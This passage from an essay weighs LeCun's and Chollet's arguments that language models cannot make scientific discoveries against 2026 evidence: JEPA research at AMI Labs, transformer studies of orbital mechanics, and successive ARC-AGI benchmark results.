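LeCun accepts part of this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview published before the year's famous proofs, he says that a system can rate its own attempts by running programs and checking proofs. He calls models that generate many candidates and select the best "no longer pure LLMs". He considers their method a very primitive kind of search because it takes place in words. He argues that people reason with mental models. For example, anyone can imagine turning a cube by 90 degrees and see that it looks the same, without using words. On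 the podcast he had compared generating and selecting answers to writing a program by producing more or less random instructions and checking which versions work.

The systems of 2026 don't refute LeCun if "LLM" means a model that writes one answer and never corrects it. But Kantrowitz had asked him specifically about models that reason step by step, and LeCun answered that "you don't actually get real reasoning out of this". His denial therefore covered the predecessors of the models that found the proofs. He may still be right that searching in words is inefficient, but it was efficient enough for OpenAI to produce its October results with a few hours of computing each.

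### What text leaves out

LeCun supports his second reason with a calculation. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child's brain has received

2,000,000 × 3,600 × 16,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

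A small child has already seen as much data as the largest LLMs have read. LeCun concludes that text alone is not enough to produce human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes, far more than the text of an encyclopaedia volume. Text is also unusually dense, because people have already chosen what was worth writing down. LeCun's better argument is that babies learn quickly. Most six-month-olds don't yet understand that unsupported objects fall, but by ten months they do, without being told.

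A network trained to predict the next observation might still learn the laws behind what it observes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict each next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

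The team then gave the network a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the force elsewhere. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits should have needed only a few examples to get this right. Its predictions were poor. When the team searched for a formula that would reproduce them, they found a nonsensical one, and a different one for each slice of the data. They concluded that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about gravity, but his laws were at least the same for every planet.

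In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford then showed that much of the failure came from how the network received its data. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. It learned their positions poorly, and without reliable distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

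Liu and colleagues made three changes. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate small errors, and let it see only the most recent positions. The last change matters because Newton's laws need very little history. Over a short interval Δt, if a is the acceleration due to gravity,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

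With all three changes, the network's internal numbers came to represent the Newtonian force. When given a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done.

The first study therefore supports LeCun's point that a network can predict well without understanding, but the second shows that a network trained to predict the next position can still learn the law. The Stanford team had an advantage over Newton because they knew which law they were looking for when they decided to hide the distant past. Neither network was trained on physics books, so the two studies are better evidence about learning from raw observations than about what an LLM can do with centuries of written physics.

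### JEPA and AMI Labs

LeCun's alternative begins with a difference between text and video. An LLM can assign a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but nobody knows how to assign probabilities to every possible next frame of a video. For example, a pen stood on its end and released will fall, but no one can tell in which direction. LeCun wants a system that predicts that the pen will fall without trying to predict the direction.

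His design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns the present observation xₜ into a list of numbers, called a representation. A second network, the predictor P, takes this list and an action aₜ and estimates the representation of what will happen next. The encoder then processes what actually happened, xₜ₊₁, and training reduces the difference between the two:

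error = ‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Because the comparison is between representations rather than pixels or words, the encoder can leave out the direction of the pen. But it could also leave out everything by giving every observation the same list of numbers, which would make the error zero and the predictions useless. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it by adding a term that keeps the representations varied.

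A system of this kind can plan by taking a sequence of possible actions and using the predictor to estimate where they would lead. It then scores the predicted final state, for example by its distance from the goal, and adjusts the actions to improve the score. LeCun says an LLM lacks this kind of search.

But errors can multiply here too, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Liu and colleagues note that this problem is worse for continuous numbers than for tokens, because choosing a token from a fixed list rounds small errors away. LeCun's remedy is to stack several levels of model. The higher levels leave out more detail and predict further ahead, just as people predict one another's behaviour without using chemistry.

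LeCun thinks that science works in the same way. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and ignores the positions of individual molecules. In answer to Wolf's doubt about asking questions, he says that a machine that could estimate how reliable its predictions were could choose the experiments whose results it was least sure of. He compares this to eight-month-olds who keep throwing their toys off a highchair to see whether they fall. Estimating its uncertainty would give a machine a reason to experiment, but only on questions it could already represent, whereas Einstein had to change what physicists meant by time.

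LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to build such systems. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that by that summer he was calling LLMs a dead end. In October the AMI researcher Quentin Garrido proposed that factory robots combine a world model with a faster system that chooses movements. Kim (김, 2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Garrido presented research in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks.

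AMI published its most ambitious claim at the end of that month. Earlier researchers had noticed that as language and vision models grow, they increasingly group things alike. If a vision model places two photographs close together, a language model tends to do the same with their captions. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that, under idealized conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The main condition is that each training pair consists of two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for the same photograph. An LLM instead learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author's style as well as a subject, so part of its representation encodes style.

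To test this, they took 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest captions according to a text model and the ten nearest images according to a vision model, and counted how many matched. About 1% would match by chance. Their JEPA scored 18.4% with 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM with 660 times as many, scored 15.4%. In a comparison on the same collection of text, a JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to match the performance of next-token prediction with 900 million.

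Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that an AI influencer announced on X that LeCun had been right. The study is good evidence that next-token prediction is a wasteful way to make text and image models agree. It provides no evidence about whether models can make discoveries, because none of its tests required a model to solve a new problem. Its theory also doesn't cover world models that take actions into account, the kind LeCun wants for planning.

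The JEPA also had some help from images, because a program with access to them wrote two of the three texts for each one. In a smaller experiment, replacing those two texts with a paraphrase by a text-only model cut the score from 10.7% to 6.0%. Qwen2.5's score counts against LeCun. The model learned from text yet scored about 15 times the chance level, so text must contain a good deal of information about how the visible world is organized.

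### Robots and self-driving cars

LeCun stood by his view in September 2026, after the first of the year's famous results. "It's still true," he said, pointing to robots and self-driving cars. He developed the point in Seoul on 12 October, saying that AI can prove theorems, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He also noted that a teenager can learn to drive with hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

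At the same event, LeCun qualified his original claim, saying that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박지은, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026). He explained that predicting the next word works very well in fields with predictable sequences, but that most of the real world is less predictable than language (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

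This supports a different claim from the one LeCun made in 2025, when Kantrowitz asked him about scientific discovery and he said that LLMs could not invent solutions to new problems. Robots' inability to clear a table is evidence that AI handles the physical world badly, which was his second reason, but it is little evidence about invention. Each ability can exist without the other, since ten-year-olds can clear tables but don't prove theorems, and the models do the reverse.

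The exception for mathematics and software also weakens LeCun's argument more than he acknowledges. In 2025 he blamed the architecture of LLMs, which is the same whatever the subject. If a model that predicts tokens can invent a proof, then predicting tokens is no barrier to invention in general. Predictability doesn't explain the exception very well either. If people could predict each line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, somebody would already have written one. Programming and mathematics are also alike in that a computer can check the result, as LeCun himself mentioned to Manyika.

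His narrower claim is more plausible. A model that knows the world mainly through text may have much less information to draw on when results can't be checked quickly and the evidence has to come from cells or materials instead of books. LeCun's own hopes for AI in chemistry and biology rest on models that learn from measurements and simulations. A chemist could use such a model to predict how a catalyst will behave and then search for a better one. He expects scientists to keep choosing the problems and to supervise these systems for a long time, as they would a PhD student.

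## Chollet: discovery needs fluid intelligence

François Chollet thinks that language models need too much training data, whereas LeCun objects to the kind of data they learn from. Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras and spent nine years at Google, set out his view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before most people had heard of LLMs. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and argued that AI researchers had mostly been measuring the skills themselves. He drew on the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

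### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Leaving out some weights and averages, Chollet's formula for a single task is

intelligence ∝ skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't provide. Chollet expresses all three in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If one system needs ten times as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill, it is a tenth as intelligent by this measure.

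On this view, high scores on familiar kinds of test are weak evidence of fluid intelligence. Chollet wrote that developers can give a system any level of skill if they supply enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program doesn't need that ability, because its programmers can work out how it should play.

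Open scientific problems are hard for a system that depends on practice, because nobody can supply worked solutions to them. But an open problem may closely resemble solved ones. A model that has practised on a huge number of proofs might prove a new theorem by familiar methods. Chollet's formula would rate it as less intelligent than a mathematician who proved the same theorem after a few years of study, even though the theorem would be just as new. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which doesn't by itself show that an inefficient learner can't make discoveries.

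### An ARC puzzle and the search for a program

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, to be a test on which practice would be of little help. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) calls it "science in miniature". Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

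In a puzzle that Willison describes, the starting grids contain single blue squares and rectangles. In the finished grids, lines join the blue squares, and any rectangle a line crosses has turned blue. A solver might first guess that all rectangles turn blue, but one example in which a rectangle away from the lines keeps its colour would rule that out. Given a new grid with everything in different places, the solver draws the lines and recolours only the rectangles they cross.

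Chollet wants machines to do this by program synthesis, an automatic search for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The search combines basic operations into candidate programs. Five operations would be enough for the blue squares: find the single blue squares, draw lines between them, find the rectangles, select those that a line crosses, and colour them blue. The search runs each candidate on the examples, discards any that gets one wrong, and then runs a remaining program on the new grid. If several remain, the shortest is usually the best choice, because a long program can fit a few examples by accident.

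There are often too many candidate programs to try them all. For example, 100 operations and five steps give 100⁵, or 10 billion, programs. A computer that tried a million per second would need almost three hours to run them all, and for ten steps it would need about three million years. Deep learning can shorten the search. A neural network trained on solved puzzles ranks the operations based on the puzzle's grids, and the search tries only the highest-ranked ones. If the network keeps five options per step, 5⁵ = 3,125 programs remain, and even ten steps leave fewer than 10 million.

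However, the network can discard the right answer. Suppose the five operations it keeps at each step include the right one 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. A five-step solution then has a 59% chance of being kept, and a ten-step solution has a 35% chance. Because the network learned from earlier puzzles, it will probably perform worst on the least familiar ones, which are the ones Chollet cares about.

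Case and Danger built a program called AlexNot to see how far search could go without a neural network. It repeatedly varies and selects programs, favouring those that compress the examples most, with guidance from pattern-matchers written as ordinary code. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. A variant recovered differential equations in physics and the life sciences from a few noisy measurements. This is closer to real science than solving puzzles with coloured grids, although scientists already knew the equations. Purely symbolic search can therefore do some fluid reasoning very cheaply, but AlexNot failed on most of the puzzles when used alone.

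### Ndea

In January 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, an AI lab that would pursue program synthesis guided by deep learning. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans* quotes the announcement, in which Chollet called the approach a different path to AI "capable of true invention, adaptation, and innovation". He thought they had a "small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people. *Ndea*, the company's profile on the start-up investor Y Combinator's site, lists a team of 15 and describes "a factory for rapid scientific advancement" that would invent and commercialize new ideas.

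Little about Ndea's methods or results is public, so it's not yet possible to judge its approach by its own work. Other teams have tried the same general approach. SOAR, which won a 2025 ARC Prize paper award, uses an LLM to search for programs and then trains the LLM on records of those searches. It solved up to 52% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. Since an LLM can be the network that guides the search, program synthesis is less of an alternative to LLMs than Ndea suggested in its announcement.

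### From 0% to 91% on the grid puzzles

For years LLMs did very badly on the first version of ARC-AGI, now called ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In an August 2024 talk, Chollet argued that LLMs could not scale to general intelligence. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarizes his view that their apparent progress on some weak points came from superficial, brittle fixes.

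Four months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement quoted by Willison, Chollet said that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". In a 2025 talk summarized by The Decoder, he credited test-time adaptation, in which a system modifies itself while it works on a new problem, rather than bigger models. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

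For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, Chollet and his colleagues removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. People with no training can solve all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop co-founded, runs the contest, and 1,455 teams entered. ARC Prize (2025) gives the winning score as 24.03%, at a computing cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples, a method Chollet had said developers use to raise a system's skill. It also reports that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

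A year later, four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25%, according to the results of 4 December 2026 reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Entries have to run offline on the contest's own hardware, so Chen could not use the large commercial models. Those models had already effectively saturated both sets of grid puzzles by March, largely because developers had surrounded them with software that organized their attempts, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

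Scaling up was not the only way to make progress. Faisal mentions a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. But a correct grid does not prove that the solver found the right rule, since a wrong rule sometimes gives the right answer. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses this doubt about ARC-AGI-1 and examines whether high-scoring models can reuse the rule in closely related cases.

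### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the player gets a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions. Nobody explains the rules or how to win, so the model has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess the goal and make a plan. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number people needed on their first encounter. To get 100%, the model must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

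Chollet expected models to be "lost" in these games. He told Fast Company Middle East in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models had more knowledge than any person but "very low ability to recombine that knowledge" when faced with something new. At first, the scores were consistent with his prediction. The best verified result on the hidden games was 0.51% at the launch and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues.

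On 3 September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another. Faisal reports that in December the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the other. The best contest entry, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it becomes too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an older model. With both features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

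Neither setting gives a model any information about the games, so the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2's scores probably reflects forgetting rather than an inability to work out rules. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. The adapter score seems more relevant to whether AI can cope with novelty, since no one expects scientists to work without remembering their last experiment. The adapter was also cheaper, with ARC Prize spending about $19,000 on GPT-6 Astra's adapter score of 99.9% and $26,000 on its standard score of 62.7%.

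GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed, and used them to plan. Zeng and colleagues had already scored about 99% on the public games by instructing Claude models to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far in the game, and revise it. This is close to the program synthesis Chollet recommends, with an LLM proposing the programs. It is also a small-scale example of abduction, which Zahavy thought LLMs could not do. Chollet seems to have been right that programs represent unfamiliar rules well, but to have underestimated how well LLMs could write those programs.

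His one remaining defence is that, in the same interview, he said solving the games "the right way" meant doing it without brute force or training on millions of games. ARC Prize (2026) says that the games can't be memorized, because the ones used for scoring are hidden. But a company could generate many similar games for practice, and nobody can tell from a score whether it did. Without that information, nobody can calculate the denominator of Chollet's formula.

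### The proofs of 2026 and the moving goalposts

Chollet had made a similar argument about programming in a March 2026 podcast. According to an automatic summary by Summify, he said coding agents succeed because tests can verify their work, not necessarily because they have more fluid intelligence. The argument extends to proofs in Lean. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team said in December that AI could now exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalized them. The team's examples were the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which it thought drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration.

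"Exhaustively" is misleading if it suggests trying everything. Even with only two options for each of the 76,000 lines in the shortened Riemann proof, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with almost 23,000 digits. Lean only checks the steps it is given, so Claude and Alpöge must have been extremely good at choosing what to try. Chollet gives that job to the neural network in program synthesis.

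The proofs don't settle how intelligent the models are by Chollet's definition, because the models had so much training. But in that case, discovery in mathematics didn't require a system that learns as efficiently as a person. Efficient learning probably matters more in fields where each new piece of data requires a slow or expensive experiment.

The foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it targets an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. This would bring the series much closer to scientific discovery. It would also raise the same difficulty that Ord raised about questions, since someone has to decide which new ideas deserve a high score.

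To a sceptic, a fourth test after three defeats looks like moving the goalposts. Chollet quotes an older version of this accusation from the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". In 2019 he replied that the critics had a point, because skill at any one task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, and the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who wrote it.

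That argument works for chess but not for ARC. Chollet made an exception for tests that require acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks, and he offered ARC as a test of fluid intelligence. A high score should therefore count as evidence of fluid intelligence, unless it came from training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests another reason to discount high scores, which is that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. But if so, the models' low scores in earlier years were not good evidence against their general intelligence either.

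The foundation replies that it built each version to expose the next gap. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A harder test is consistent with that aim. In March, when the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that even a near-perfect score would not mean human-level AI, because each game takes only minutes to learn and people keep learning for decades. In the podcast that month, he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2030, when he thought ARC-AGI would have reached at least its sixth version.

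The charge is therefore unfair as a criticism of the tests, but fairer as a criticism of Chollet's explanation of why models failed them. He said in March that the whole approach left models with very little ability to combine what they knew in an unfamiliar situation. Less than six months later, one model was learning unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people.
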